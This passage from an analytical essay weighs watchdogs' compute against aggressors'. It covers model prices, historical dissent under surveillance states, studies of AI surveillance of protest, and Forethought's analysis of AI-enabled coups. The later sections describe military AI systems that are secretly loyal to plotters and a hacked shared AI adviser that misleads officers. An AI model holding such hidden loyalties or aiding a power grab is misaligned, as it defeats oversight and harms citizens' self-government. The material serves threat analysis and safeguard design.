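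These forecasts are consistent with the falling price of a fixed capability. The FrontierMath example needed fewer tokens at the end of 2025 than in April for the same level of performance. Bills rise when people ask for harder tasks. A checker whose task stays the same from year to year gets the full benefit of falling prices. But if it has to follow an aggressor into more complicated schemes, it may need agents where a chatbot used to be enough, and a check that would have cost $1,000 could cost $30,000.

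### What a checker could rent in December 2026

Amazon released Ergo, an open-weight model, on 1 December 2026. Amazon (2026) reports that Ergo completed 65.4% of tasks on the company's own coding test, built from tasks it had kept out of training, and that Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 completed 85.3%. Ergo averaged $1.41 per task, about 10% less than Kimi K3.1 Pro, the next-best open-weight model on that test.

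Two tries with Ergo would cost $2.82 and, by the formula for repeated attempts, succeed 88% of the time, slightly more often than one try with Opus. That assumes the attempts are independent and somebody can tell which one worked, as programmers often can by running tests on the code. The gap between the models was much wider on very long tasks, where Ergo succeeded 20.5% of the time and Opus 60.1%. Four independent attempts with Ergo would nearly close that gap too, but a model that fails a long task may well fail at the same point each time.

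ModelIndex.ai's *Amazon Ergo API Pricing & Speed* (2026) listed Ergo at $0.90 to $1.00 per million tokens read and $2.70 to $3.00 per million written. These prices are about three times the price assumed earlier for the first reading of a large leak, so that reading would cost about $10,000 instead of $3,450.

A checker using such a model lags behind the frontier by an amount that depends on the measure. The general lag was about three months in October 2025 and four in early 2026. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives longer lags for particular skills: six to seven months in hacking (an October 2026 estimate) and about seven in reasoning about photographs of half-built furniture. *How far behind are open models?* compared 17 tests and found a lag of four to six months on public tests and eight to ten on private ones, which developers can't train for.

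Ergo shows the same pattern. It beat Opus 5.5 by three points on DeepSWE, a public coding test, but trailed it by 20 on Amazon's unpublished tasks. An investigation is more like a private test, since nobody has published the answers, so checkers who rely on open weights should probably plan for the longer lag.

### A million-dollar check, three years later

Suppose a check costs $1 million today, the aggressor spends $100 million a year, and the price of computation falls tenfold each year. After three years, the check costs $1,000 if it still needs the same amount of computation. But if the aggressor's budget stays the same, it now buys a thousand times as much computation, and some checks need more computation as the aggressor uses more.

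| How the work of checking grows with the aggressor's | Work needed after three years | Cost after three years |
|---|---|---|
| Not at all (threshold task) | The same | $1,000 |
| With the square root | 32 times as much | $32,000 |
| In proportion (race task) | 1,000 times as much | $1 million |
| With the square | 1,000,000 times as much | $1 billion |

The algebra is short. Let q be the price of a unit of compute and B the aggressor's budget, so that the aggressor buys A = B/q. A race task needs kA units, which cost

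q × kA = q × k × (B/q) = kB

A race task costs the checker the same share of the aggressor's budget at any compute price, because the price cancels out. A threshold task needs a fixed amount of compute K, which costs qK, so it gets cheaper as the price falls. If the compute a check needs grows with the square of the aggressor's compute, the check costs kB²/q, so it gets more expensive as the price falls. For example, a platform that compares every pair of accounts would pay more after a price drop if the aggressor used its savings to create more accounts.

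Assuming that the aggressor's budget stays constant favors the checker. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* estimates that Anthropic's compute spending is growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold. If an aggressor's spending quadrupled each year, the race task in the table would cost $64 million after three years. Use within a company can grow much faster than that for a while. As of October 2026, OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents, valued at public prices, had recently been doubling roughly every month.

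Falling prices also make new attacks affordable. Epoch AI's researchers used GLM 5.3, an open-weight model, to turn security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received the fixes. Each attack cost roughly $1,000. If that fell to $1, cheaper compute would do little to help Firefox's developers unless they also got the fixes to users sooner.

A checker gets the lower price only by waiting. Someone documenting abuses for a future trial can put off an expensive analysis until it costs a few hundred dollars, as long as the evidence survives, but a network defender can't wait. So falling prices help most with documenting abuses and going to court, which rarely needed much compute anyway.

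### Budgets side by side

Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, a rate of close to $40 billion a year. In all of 2023 it spent $433 million. Its revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $17 billion, according to *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026), so compute and infrastructure spending equaled more than half of revenue. OpenAI had committed to spending about $50 billion in 2026.

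Epoch AI, the source of many of these estimates, is itself a kind of watchdog, and Epoch AI (2026) reports that it raised over $10 million in 2025. The table compares this with the round budgets of two hypothetical organisations, and assumes that each can spend 5% of its money on compute.

| Checker | Yearly budget | How long Anthropic takes to spend that on compute | A twentieth, for the checker's own compute |
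|---|---|---|---|
| Small investigative group (invented) | $2 million | 26 minutes | $100,000 |
| Epoch AI (money raised in 2025) | $10 million | A little over 2 hours | $500,000 |
| Large nonprofit newsroom (invented) | $50 million | 11 hours | $2.5 million |

Even the small group could read a leak the size of the Panama Papers several times over, and measuring a parity gap would cost it almost nothing. Only the large newsroom could pay for a leading model to hold 20 million conversations, at $2.4 million, and that would take its whole budget. Organisations can also pool their money, as the newspapers behind the Panama Papers pooled their reporters. Pooling works well for threshold tasks, since all of them can use what one group finds.

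A full ablation test requires repeating a model's training, which is beyond all three. Epoch AI lists 5.8 × 10²⁴ operations for Kimi K2.5 and, much less certainly, 6.6 × 10²⁵ for GPT-5 and 5 × 10²⁶ for xAI's Grok 4. On chips that sustain 10¹⁵ operations a second and rent for $5 an hour, the three runs would cost about $8 million, $92 million and $690 million. The usual fall in prices helps less here because much of it comes from better models and methods. An investigator who wants to know what the original training did has to repeat the original method, so only cheaper chips would reduce the cost.

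A race task could be just as unaffordable. An aggressor who controlled 1% of Anthropic's compute would have $400 million worth a year. A check that needed only a hundredth of that would cost $4 million, more than the large newsroom's entire compute budget.

Staff don't get cheaper either. A reporter on a $60,000 salary would need nine weeks to read the files that AI had picked out of a large leak. That time would cost about $10,000, slightly more than the AI did. If compute becomes ten times cheaper, the reporter's time will still cost the same. In November 2026, Epoch AI tested six models, including Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, on tasks from its own work, and none met the standard it sets for employees. A watchdog therefore can't yet replace its analysts with AI.

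### What money doesn't buy

A checker can't buy access to a model that the owner won't sell, however large its budget, and the published lags leave out the better models that companies keep in-house. On the very long tasks in Amazon's test, Anthropic's previous Opus model succeeded 5.7% of the time and its current one 60.1%, which gives an idea of how much one generation can improve performance. If an aggressor had that much of a lead, a checker would need about 16 independent attempts to match the aggressor's chance of success on one attempt, and would have to recognise which attempt had worked.

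Cotra's proposal to make companies sell whatever they use internally would remove this obstacle, but it might also give attackers the same abilities. A narrower rule could give auditors temporary access, which might be enough for a debate over a single claim.

Chips are scarce as well as expensive, so a newsroom that wants them next week has to bid against AI companies. Axios reported in April 2026 that the industry wasn't buying enough compute to meet demand, even with nearly $700 billion of investment expected that year, and Epoch AI still described demand as exceeding supply in November. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Anthropic bought $5 billion of short-term compute in the third quarter and had commitments totaling $895.4 billion.

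A small order, such as eight chips for a week, will usually go through because it hardly matters to a cloud company. Supply is also growing fast. By Epoch AI's measure, the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6 times in a year. Urgent orders are harder to fill. If a vote is one week away, a checker needs 56 chips immediately to handle the conversations that eight chips could handle in seven weeks, and an aggressor could have reserved those chips months earlier.

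A provider can also close an account, as Facebook did to the researchers who were recording its political adverts. Open weights help a good deal, because a checker that loses one host can move to another. Nine companies were offering Ergo two days after its release. A checker could also run its own copy, but it would need the hardware. Ergo has 1.1 trillion parameters, which fill 550 gigabytes even at half a byte each, far more than a home graphics card holds. Slashdot's *Amazon Releases Its First Open-Weight Model 'Ergo'* (2026) quotes a report that Amazon tuned the model for its own chips, and that it was unclear how easily others could run it at first.

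Epoch AI found in August 2025 that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card matched the benchmark scores of frontier models within a year. A reporter with such a card can keep working with a model about as good as last year's best, even after every cloud company has closed their account.

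## Dissent and exposure under states with better technology

A reporter with one graphics card and a model as good as last year's best would still be far better equipped than the people who exposed and resisted governments in the twentieth century. They had crowbars, typewriters and tape recorders, and faced states with secret police, armies and control of broadcasting. Hardly any of these conflicts involved computers, so the two sides can only be compared by staff, money and equipment, which makes history a loose guide to compute parity. But it can refute the claim that the worse-equipped side always loses, and help identify what the weaker side relied on instead.

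### A burglary in Pennsylvania

On the night of 8 March 1971, eight opponents of the Vietnam War broke into a small FBI office in Media, Pennsylvania, and took more than 1,000 documents. They had watched the building for months, and one of them had visited posing as a student and seen no alarm. They mailed selected documents anonymously to newspapers. Most newsrooms at first declined to publish them, but *The Washington Post* confirmed they were authentic and ran the story on its front page.

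The FBI put about 200 of its thousands of agents on the case and had a sketch of the woman who had visited the office. Patrick Eddington of the Cato Institute writes that the FBI came close but never identified any of the burglars.

The most important stolen document was a routing slip bearing the phrase "COINTELPRO—New Left". Carl Stern, a reporter for NBC News, saw it in March 1972 and filed a freedom-of-information request to find out what the phrase meant. According to Today in Civil Liberties History's *Activists Raid FBI Office in Media, PA*, no other stolen document contained the word COINTELPRO. Stern had to sue, and got the first papers in 1973. COINTELPRO was a secret programme, begun in 1956, in which the FBI used informers, forged letters and planted rumours to disrupt political groups. The Senate's Church Committee exposed it fully from 1975 onwards. Congress then set up permanent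 committees to oversee the intelligence agencies, and in 1978 it began requiring court orders for national security wiretaps inside the United States.

Other events besides the burglary contributed. J. Edgar Hoover, the FBI's director, died in 1972, the Watergate scandal made Congress much less trusting, and a December 1974 newspaper report that the CIA had spied on Americans led directly to the committee. The burglary cost almost nothing, but it took a reporter, a judge and the Senate four years to get from one unexplained word to a public account.

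It would be harder to repeat. The files were on paper, so there was no log of who had read them, and nobody had photographed the visitor. If the office had had a camera, an FBI with facial recognition could have searched driving-licence photographs for a match instead of showing people a sketch.

### Typewriters, duplicators and cassettes

Soviet citizens couldn't legally run a private press, and offices kept photocopiers under lock. Dissidents typed banned texts with several sheets of carbon paper and passed the copies to readers, some of whom typed more. This practice was called samizdat, Russian for self-publishing. Its best-known periodical, *A Chronicle of Current Events*, recorded arrests, trials and searches in a deliberately dry style from 1968 until the early 1980s.

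Copying like this is hard to stop. Suppose each copy leads a reader to type five more. After six rounds, one original has produced 5⁶ = 15,625 copies in the latest round alone. If the police seize a share s of the copies before anyone retypes them, each copy leads on average to

5 × (1 − s)

new ones, and circulation keeps growing unless the police seize more than 80%. Police who seize half only slow it down, because each copy still leads to 2.5 more. Police who seize 85% end it, because each copy leads to only 0.75. The five is an invented number, but the arithmetic means that a fairly modest improvement in surveillance could turn growth into decline.

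The KGB, the Soviet secret police, knew a good deal about the *Chronicle*. It arrested the first editor, Natalya Gorbanevskaya, in 1969, and a wave of arrests stopped publication from late 1972 until 1974. Foreign radio stations read samizdat texts to Soviet listeners, so a few typed copies could reach a very large audience. The *Chronicle* succeeded as documentation but mostly failed as resistance, since the KGB had closed it down by 1983. A few years later, Mikhail Gorbachev relaxed censorship from above.

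The Polish underground press worked on a much larger scale. When the government imposed martial law in December 1981, it interned thousands of members of the trade union Solidarity, cut telephone lines and put soldiers on the streets. Within months Solidarity's supporters were printing newspapers again, on duplicators and presses they had hidden or smuggled in. The weekly *Tygodnik Mazowsze* printed tens of thousands of copies per issue. The secret police had informers throughout the opposition and often seized presses, but the editors, printers and distributors worked in separate groups, so an arrest in one group seldom exposed the others.

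In June 1989 Solidarity won nearly every seat it could contest in a partly free election. The newspapers had helped hold the movement together for seven years. But Poland also had ruinous debts, a Catholic Church that sheltered the opposition, new strikes in 1988 and a Soviet leader who wouldn't send tanks. Solidarity received money from abroad, including from the CIA, so it was better equipped than it looked.

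In Iran, the Shah had an army of about 400,000, a feared secret police called SAVAK, and control of radio and television. His main opponent, Ayatollah Khomeini, was in exile, first in Iraq and from October 1978 near Paris. Supporters recorded Khomeini's speeches, sometimes over the telephone, copied them onto cassettes and passed them through mosques and bazaars. Even people who couldn't read could follow them. The authorities knew about the tapes, but anyone with two recorders could make more copies.

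The Shah left in January 1979, and on 11 February the army declared itself neutral. Strikes, which had almost halted oil exports by the end of 1978, probably did more to bring this about than cassettes. The Shah was also ill with cancer and hesitated between concessions and force. Cheap cassette copying also helped Khomeini take power, and he then set up an authoritarian state of his own.

### What the Stasi knew

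East Germany is the strongest evidence against the idea that better information keeps a regime safe. In 1989 its secret police, the Stasi, had about 91,000 full-time staff, or one for every 180 of the country's 16.4 million people. It also had at least 170,000 informers, which brought the ratio to about one in 60. The opposition had a few duplicating machines, rooms in churches and hardly any money.

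The Stasi knew most of East Germany's opposition activists by name. In June 1989 it counted around 160 opposition groups with some 2,500 active members. On 31 August its chief, Erich Mielke, asked senior officers whether another uprising like the one in June 1953 was coming, and a colonel assured him that it wasn't. On 9 October about 70,000 people marched through Leipzig, many times the membership of all the groups the Stasi had counted.

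The Stasi's files recorded what people had said and done, but whether someone protests also depends on how many others do. Suppose ten people are all unhappy with the government. One will protest alone, another will join once one person is protesting, a third once two are, and so on up to the tenth, who waits for nine. All ten end up protesting, because each person who joins prompts the next. But if the second person is slightly more cautious and also waits for two others, nobody joins the first. The average number of people they wait for has risen only from 4.5 to 4.6, so an agency that measured the public mood quite accurately could easily have expected the same result from both groups.

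Even with a correct forecast, the leadership wouldn't have known what to do. Some 8,000 armed police, soldiers and militiamen were waiting in Leipzig, and many people expected a massacre. Three local party officials joined the conductor Kurt Masur and others in a public appeal for calm, the leadership in Berlin gave no clear order, and the local commanders held back. Two activists filmed the march from a church tower and got the tape to West German television, which much of East Germany could watch. The footage aired the next day, a month before the Berlin Wall opened.

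Other causes were at least as important as the marches. Hungary had opened its border with Austria in September, and tens of thousands of East Germans left that way. East Germany was close to insolvency, and Soviet troops stayed in their barracks. The Stasi had reported many of these problems to the leadership, which had no answer to them.

### Beijing, Hong Kong and Minsk

Four months before the Leipzig march, the Chinese army had fired on protesters in Beijing. The movement around Tiananmen Square had enormous crowds, and foreign television crews were in the city. General Xu Qinxian, who commanded one of the army's best units, refused to lead it against the demonstrators. The leadership removed Xu and brought in troops from several regions, who killed hundreds of people and perhaps thousands. The government's advantage in 1989 was having enough soldiers who would obey, not surveillance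 technology.

Protests against an extradition bill began in Hong Kong in 2019. Police estimated that 338,000 people, about 4.5% of the population, marched on 16 June, while organisers claimed two million. Protesters organised by encrypted message, covered their faces and used laser pointers against cameras. They forced the government to withdraw the bill, and *The Future of Nonviolent Resistance* (Chenoweth 2020) credits the movement with carrying pro-democracy parties to victory in that November's local elections. In June 2020 Beijing imposed a national security law, and within about a year most leading opposition figures were in prison, on trial or abroad. Surveillance helped to identify protesters, but the decisive step was the security law, which the city's residents had no vote on.

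In Belarus, huge crowds protested after President Alexander Lukashenko claimed 80% of the vote in August 2020. Police detained nearly 7,000 people in the first few days and beat many of them. A few officers resigned publicly, but most stayed, and Russia offered a police reserve in case they didn't. Lukashenko stayed in power even though victims described the beatings to reporters and, in 2021, a group of hackers called the Cyber Partisans copied police databases and published some of the contents.

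### Counting the campaigns that nobody remembers

Successful campaigns are more likely to be remembered and recorded than failed ones. Suppose 30 of 100 peaceful campaigns succeeded. If historians recorded all 30 successes but only 40% of the 70 failures, their list would have 58 campaigns and a success rate of 52% instead of the true 30%.

Harvard Magazine's *The Harvard Professor Who Quantified Democracy* (2025) reports that political scientist Erica Chenoweth suspected early on that the famous successes of nonviolent campaigns were outliers. To check, Chenoweth and Maria Stephan tried to list every mass campaign between 1900 and 2006 that had at least 1,000 participants and sought to overthrow a regime, expel an occupier or secede. They counted a campaign as successful if it reached its goal within a year of its peak. They found that 53% of major nonviolent campaigns had succeeded, compared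 with about a quarter of armed ones. They also found no statistical link between success and the state's military power or wealth, which is the result most relevant to parity.

In Chenoweth's updated count, which runs to 2019, 51% of nonviolent campaigns and 26% of violent ones succeeded overall. But nonviolent success fell from 65% in the 1990s to under 34% after 2010, and violent success fell to 8%. The Ash Center's Nonviolent Action Lab reports that mass movements demanding democracy have failed in about 90% of cases since 2010. That figure covers a narrower group of movements, so it isn't directly comparable with Chenoweth's.

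The evidence that peaceful campaigns succeed more often than violent ones is also weaker than its fame suggests. Dworschak (2023), in *Civil resistance in the streetlight*, reran the original analysis. In the version that adjusted for the most other factors, the estimated advantage of nonviolence was smaller than its standard error (0.43 compared with 0.68). Dworschak also argues that failed peaceful campaigns leave less of a trace than failed armed revolts, so the original list of campaigns probably lacks peaceful failures. An earlier critic had named 13 missing campaigns in South America, of which 11 were peaceful, and only three of those 11 succeeded. In Dworschak's simulations, adding a single failed peaceful campaign was enough on average to overturn the main finding.

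Chenoweth and Stephan had themselves tested for missing failures by treating half of the violent campaigns as failed peaceful ones, and violence still did no better than nonviolence. This is some evidence that violence doesn't work better, but the test didn't adjust for other differences between the campaigns. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for Peaceful Resistance?*, Crabtree and Holbein (2026) also find no clear basis for a large nonviolent advantage, but they stress that they found no evidence that nonviolence backfires.

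Whether poorly equipped people ever win, and how often, matters more to the question of parity than whether peaceful campaigns beat violent ones. They clearly do win sometimes. But if the list is missing some failed campaigns, the true success rate is below 51%, and military power may not be as irrelevant as it appears.

AI surveillance probably doesn't explain most of the decline in campaigns' success rates. The rates were already falling when police forces began buying facial recognition in large quantities, and in 2020 Chenoweth blamed the campaigns more than the states. Average peak participation had dropped from 2.7% of the population in the 1990s to 1.3%, and movements relied too much on street marches and social media, which bring out crowds quickly but don't build organisations that can plan or negotiate. More than half also had violent fringes, up from about a third. By 2025 Chenoweth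 gave more weight to a fall in defections, especially among security forces.

### Facial recognition and protest in China

Comparing places with more and less AI isn't enough to show whether it suppresses protest. Police buy AI cameras where they expect trouble, so the cameras could appear to cause the protests. *AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023) addresses this problem by using variation in the weather.

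The researchers collected 9,267 reports of protests, demands and threats in China between 2014 and 2020, and matched them with government contracts for facial recognition. When unrest rose in a prefecture (a unit below the province), its police bought more facial recognition the next quarter. The researchers then used 18 weather measurements, such as rain, wind and thunder, to predict when unrest was likely, taking into account whether people were protesting elsewhere in China that day. Local police can't control the weather, so the researchers could test whether the same kind of weather led to less unrest where police already had more AI.

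Police AI weakened the effect of favourable weather on unrest. Weather that was one standard deviation more favourable to unrest raised it by 0.92 standard deviations where the stock of police AI was average, and by about 0.69, a quarter less, where the stock was one standard deviation larger. When police had also bought high-resolution cameras, the reduction was at least half. Cameras alone had no detectable effect, and neither did AI bought by hospitals, schools and other non-police bodies. These two null results make it less likely that the pattern arose because well-run cities had both more technology and less protest.

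The main estimate, a quarter less unrest, is imprecise, and in the simplest version it narrowly misses the usual threshold for statistical significance. A reduction of that size would be a real advantage for a government but would leave three quarters of the unrest in place. The estimate also mostly concerns local unrest, which the Chinese state has survived for decades without AI. Beraja and colleagues don't claim that AI is the main reason for China's stability.

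A team led by a researcher named Zhang used 51,611 Chinese procurement contracts to separate surveillance of the public from surveillance of the state's own frontline workers (Brown University Population Studies and Training Center, 2026). These workers include grid workers, who monitor households and settle disputes in a small area. Cities track frontline workers with GPS, body cameras and AI "smart platforms". The team argues that each kind of surveillance can reduce protest on its own, and that the two may reinforce each other.

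SSRC's *Under Watchful Eyes* reports that human and digital surveillance both reduce protests in China, but that only a larger number of human agents makes a complaint less likely to grow into unrest. The agents know the residents and can reassure them or promise to pass on a grievance. This fits another study's finding that cameras add little by themselves, although the two studies disagree on whether cameras alone reduce protest. *Limited Deterrence, Strong Preemption* suggests that such conflicts may arise because researchers lump together visible cameras, which make people cautious, and software that identifies people so that the police can intervene.

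Fear of being watched may also wear off. Chen and Zhan (2025) argue in *Does Digital Surveillance Boost Citizen Compliance?* that surveillance in China makes people more compliant at first, but that the effect weakens as they get used to being monitored and reassess the risk of disobeying.

### What made the cheap methods work

Four conditions recur in the successful cases: surveillance required many people, insiders defected or leaked, foreigners were paying attention, and armed men didn't want to shoot. AI has affected some of these much more than others.

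The need for people has weakened most. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (2026) describes a dramatic fall in the cost and labour of mass surveillance, and Beraja and colleagues found that Chinese police forces hired fewer officers the year after buying AI, with more of the new recruits in desk jobs. Suppose every East German in 1989 had produced 5,000 tokens of messages and calls a day. That would be 82 billion tokens, which a cheap open model could read for about $25,000 a day at the price assumed earlier for reading a leak, or $9 million a year. Paying 91,000 officers $20,000 each would cost $1.8 billion, about 200 times as much. (The officers also followed, questioned and arrested people, which the model can't do.)

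Even if AI makes surveillance material cheap to read, the state still faces what Lian, in *The Limits of Authoritarian AI*, calls the autocrat's calibration dilemma. With any system that predicts who is dangerous, the state must trade off missing real opponents against accusing innocent people. The table applies three hypothetical settings for such a system to East Germany's 2,500 activists.

| Setting | Activists flagged | Other people flagged | Share of flags that are right |
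|---|---|---|---|
| Loose: catches 95%, wrongly flags 1% of others | 2,375 | 164,000 | 1.4% |
| Medium: catches 80%, wrongly flags 0.1% | 2,000 | 16,400 | 11% |
| Strict: catches 50%, wrongly flags 0.01% | 1,250 | 1,640 | 43% |

Lian doesn't expect better engineering to remove the dilemma, but a more accurate system would make every row less bad, and a ruler who doesn't mind punishing the innocent can choose the loose setting. The backlash may also be smaller than it was against the Stasi. In *The Social Costs of Digital vs. In-Person Surveillance*, Xu (2020) found in an experiment with more than 500 Chinese students that digital surveillance does less damage than human informers to people's trust in each other and in the regime, though both discourage people from taking part in civic life.

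Facial recognition has also weakened the protection that large crowds give protesters. If police can arrest 2,500 people in an evening, each person's chance of arrest is 5% in a crowd of 50,000 and 1% in a crowd of 250,000. But if software can later identify one face in five, the risk of identification is 20% in both crowds. Russia has started to identify protesters this way. OVD-Info's *How Russian state uses cameras against protesters* counted at least 454 detentions in 2021 that were made after a protest had ended, 363 of them connected with a single rally for the opposition leader Alexei Navalny. It links the increase in such detentions to facial recognition and the monitoring of social networks. Reuters' *Court cases that used Russian surveillance as evidence* examined more than 2,000 Moscow cases and found that cameras had played an important part in the arrests of hundreds of protesters.

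Police can also detain people before a protest. According to Biometric Update's *Russia allegedly using facial recognition to preventatively detain protesters*, OVD-Info counted 141 preventive detentions with facial recognition in 2022. That is a small number, but in the example of the ten unhappy people, detaining only the first one keeps the other nine at home, provided the police know whom to pick.

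Insiders are under more pressure, though the evidence for this is weaker. Tracking grid workers by phone should make it harder for them to overlook a meeting or warn a neighbour, and access logs help employers find leakers. But leaks still happen, and no study has measured how many leaks AI surveillance has prevented.

Foreign attention has weakened mainly for political reasons. The Ash Center's *Countering Autocratization* reports that sanctions and public shaming are less effective than they used to be, and that Western democracies are cutting their support for democratic movements. Domestic surveillance may weaken foreign attention further. In an experiment by Karpa (2026), reminders of surveillance discouraged people from expressing political views, mainly those who followed foreign media. These people are also the most likely to carry news into and out of the country.

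Security forces' reluctance to shoot has probably mattered most, and AI surveillance has had little to do with its decline so far. In Belgrade in 2000, police ignored an order to fire on the crowd, and some later said they thought they had seen a friend or cousin in it. Harvard Magazine reports that governments have since trained their forces to overcome this reluctance, purged officers of doubtful loyalty and brought in outsiders, as Bahrain did with Saudi troops, none of which requires a computer. Activism, Influence and Change's *Why do some Gen Z protests succeed and others fail?* (2025) finds a similar pattern in recent protests by young people, which succeeded where governments were divided or vulnerable, as in Bangladesh and Nepal, and failed where the security forces stayed united, as in Iran and Morocco. Machines that do the soldiers' work would remove the reluctance altogether,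 but none of these governments had them.

More compute would solve only some of dissidents' problems. It can't keep cameras from recording their faces or make a foreign government care, but it might help them decide whom to approach. Chenoweth and two colleagues found that winning over carefully chosen supporters of a regime can set off a cascade of defections even when a movement is small, and Chenoweth's laboratory has been studying whether AI can help find supporters who are wavering. A cheap model can read leaked documents, and searching public records for business owners or officials with doubts is much like that. Somebody then has to win their trust. James Lawson, who organised lunch-counter sit-ins in Nashville during the American civil rights movement, spent months listening to people in their homes before planning an action.

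## When exposure leads to restraint

A finding leads to restraint only if people believe it and enough of them expect others to act on it too. Someone then has to withhold something the aggressor needs, such as labour, money, legal authority or force.

Each step depends on the one before, so the probabilities multiply. Suppose a checker has an 80% chance of finding the evidence. The people who matter believe it 70% of the time, manage to coordinate in 40% of those cases, and succeed half the times they act. The chance of restraint is then

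0.8 × 0.7 × 0.4 × 0.5 ≈ 11%

The chance of restraint would rise to 14% if more compute made the checker certain to find the evidence, and to 22% if the chance of coordination doubled. These numbers are invented, but a checker who already finds most of the evidence can't gain much by finding the rest.

| Step | What has to happen | Where compute comes in |
|---|---|---|
| Finding | Someone obtains evidence and confirms it | Reading files, testing systems |
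| Belief | People who can act accept the evidence | Checking signatures, answering propaganda |
| Coordination | They expect others to act too | Hardly at all, if they have a channel they trust |
| Action | Someone withholds labour, money, legal authority or force | Mostly in defending or disabling computer systems |

### What soldiers expect of other soldiers

Coordination matters most in a military coup. Tom Davidson of Forethought explained why in an August 2025 interview on the podcast AXRP (episode *46*), drawing on Naunihal Singh's book *Seizing Power*. Soldiers don't want to fight each other, so most of them side with whoever they expect to win. Plotters therefore try to make victory look certain. They may capture a radio station and announce that the army supports them, or call the generals together, declare that everyone present has agreed, and wait to see whether anyone objects.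 Davidson thinks a tenth of an army could win this way even if most of the other soldiers preferred the old government, as long as they didn't know that the others did too.

An officer's choice can be put as a small calculation. Let p be the officer's estimate of the chance that the coup fails, L the punishment for resisting a coup that succeeds, and M the punishment for joining one that fails. Resisting is the safer choice when

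p > L / (L + M)

If the plotters would punish resistance four times as harshly as a court would punish treason, p has to exceed 80%. An officer who believes every word of an exposé but gives the coup even odds will still go along with it. (The formula leaves out conscience, which presumably counted for something when General Xu refused to lead troops into Beijing in 1989.)

Publishing the evidence takes little compute and can raise p, because everyone who sees it on a front page knows that others have seen it too. A confidential warning to each general also takes little compute but has much less effect, even if it contains the same facts.

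The aggressor can use AI to lower p. In one of Forethought's scenarios, most of an army relies on the same AI adviser for strategy. The plotters hack it and use it to tell everyone at once that the coup already has broad support. More chips wouldn't help a checker reach those officers. The officers would need a second source of advice that the plotters hadn't compromised.

### When the aggressor can replace whoever refuses

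Even well-coordinated refusal works only if the aggressor needs the people who refuse. Davidson gives the example of Ghana, where a military government eventually handed power back because too much of society wouldn't cooperate with it. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar argue that sufficiently advanced AI could do the work of those who stopped cooperating, which would make strikes and civil disobedience ineffective. It could also replace the aggressor's supporters after the coup, so the aggressor wouldn't have to worry about them changing sides.

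Suppose 30% of a country's workers go on strike. If people do all the work, about 30% of it stops. If AI already does 90% of the work, the same strike stops only about 3%.

Citizens may lose financial leverage too. Forethought compares this to the "resource curse" of some oil states, whose governments are funded by oil revenue and so depend less on taxpayers. A government that got most of its revenue from AI companies could similarly afford to ignore a tax boycott. Automation can also weaken legal authority from within, for example if a head of state replaces the staff of an electoral commission with AI loyal to the head of state.

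Better findings hardly matter if the people who act on them have lost their leverage. In the example at the start, cutting the chance that action succeeds from 50% to 5% reduces the chance of restraint from 11% to 1.1%, and perfect evidence would raise it only to 1.4%.

### How much power stays in other hands

The argument about strikes is strongest when AI can do every job, which may be a long way off for many jobs. Forethought itself doesn't expect full automation to arrive suddenly. Until it does, a small strike in the right place can still stop a lot of work. Data centres need electricity, cooling and repairs, so a few thousand technicians might have more leverage than millions of office workers whose jobs AI can do.

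Partial automation is less reassuring in an army. Past coups have succeeded with just a few battalions when the plotters kept other forces from intervening. Davidson told AXRP that a coup could succeed if 10% of military AI systems were secretly loyal and the other 90% did nothing in a crisis.

Soldiers can stop a coup that depends on them by staying in their barracks. But if the plotters have enough machines to act without them, staying in barracks helps the plotters, and soldiers have to actively oppose the coup. That is far more dangerous and depends much more on knowing what everyone else will do. Partial automation therefore makes public exposure more important, at least while most of the force is still human.

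Other institutions also keep their own power. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* considers a private company the least likely kind of AI project to end up ruling the world, because its government starts with far more force, can monitor it and can take it over. Governments don't face that constraint, but other countries could threaten them with war or withhold components needed to make chips. 80,000 Hours points out that rival companies might also catch up if AI-driven progress fizzles or success comes to depend less on expensive training and more on inference.

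These replies are weaker if one project pulls far ahead. Cotra worries that a company could keep its best AI to itself and quickly develop weapons that threaten even the US military. The government would then have had to act before it could see the danger clearly. A government can also see a company's growing power and decide to share in it.

Another reply is that AI systems could themselves refuse unlawful orders. If developers managed this, an automated army might be harder to turn against the constitution than a human one. But Forethought notes that the military AI of 2025 only followed instructions and left it to human operators to obey the law. Commanders may not trust a machine to overrule them. In a constitutional crisis, the authorities may disagree about what the law requires, and an aggressor could use AI to write a persuasive legal case for the coup.

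Forethought more tentatively suggests forbidding fully autonomous weapons from firing on citizens at home. Only human soldiers could then put down an uprising, so their reluctance to shoot would still matter. Someone would have to verify that the weapons followed the rule, and a secret loyalty is among the hardest things for an auditor to find.

### Estimates from November 2026

*Paths to extreme power concentration* (nonplus, 2026), published in Forethought's newsletter, estimates the probabilities of different routes to that outcome. It puts the chance that fewer than 25 people end up controlling humanity's future at about 23%, assuming that superintelligence arrives this century and that AI systems reliably do what the people controlling them intend. If there is a 50% chance that both assumptions hold, the estimated chance of reaching that outcome in this way is about 12%.

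Most of the risk involves a head of government. In the two largest routes, either an autocracy overtakes the democracies in AI or the head of a democratic government teams up with a leading AI company. Routes involving only a company leader add up to about 8%, mainly because the company's own government would probably notice the company's growing power and could step in.

These figures are one person's judgements, and their ranges are wide. Some are gut estimates, and the rest come from a simple model whose inputs are more detailed gut estimates. Using a model can keep the judgements consistent, but it doesn't make them more accurate.

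If the estimates are even roughly right, they weaken the premise that exposure leads to restraint. An auditor who discovers that a company is plotting a power grab can tell the government, which has police and an army. That works for the routes that account for 8 of the 23 percentage points. In most of the others, the person in charge of the police and the army is the aggressor or one of the aggressor's partners, so the auditor has to persuade a court, a legislature, an army or another country instead. The 8% may be low partly because governments can see what companies are doing, in which case exposure already restrains companies to some extent.

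### Safeguards that would help checkers

Forethought recommends several measures that would strengthen different steps between a finding and restraint.

The paper recommends that AI companies share powerful capabilities with more people. Auditors and employees would get the AI that does AI research, so that nobody could build a secret loyalty too sophisticated for others to detect. Strategic AI would go to the public where that is safe, and otherwise to groups that include auditors and representatives of all political parties. People who secure critical systems would get hacking tools before anyone else. In an interview with Qureshi of 80,000 Hours recorded in December 2025, Hadshar added courts and investigative journalists to the list of recipients. This access would narrow the gap in quality between the aggressor's AI and the checker's without giving the checker nearly as many chips.

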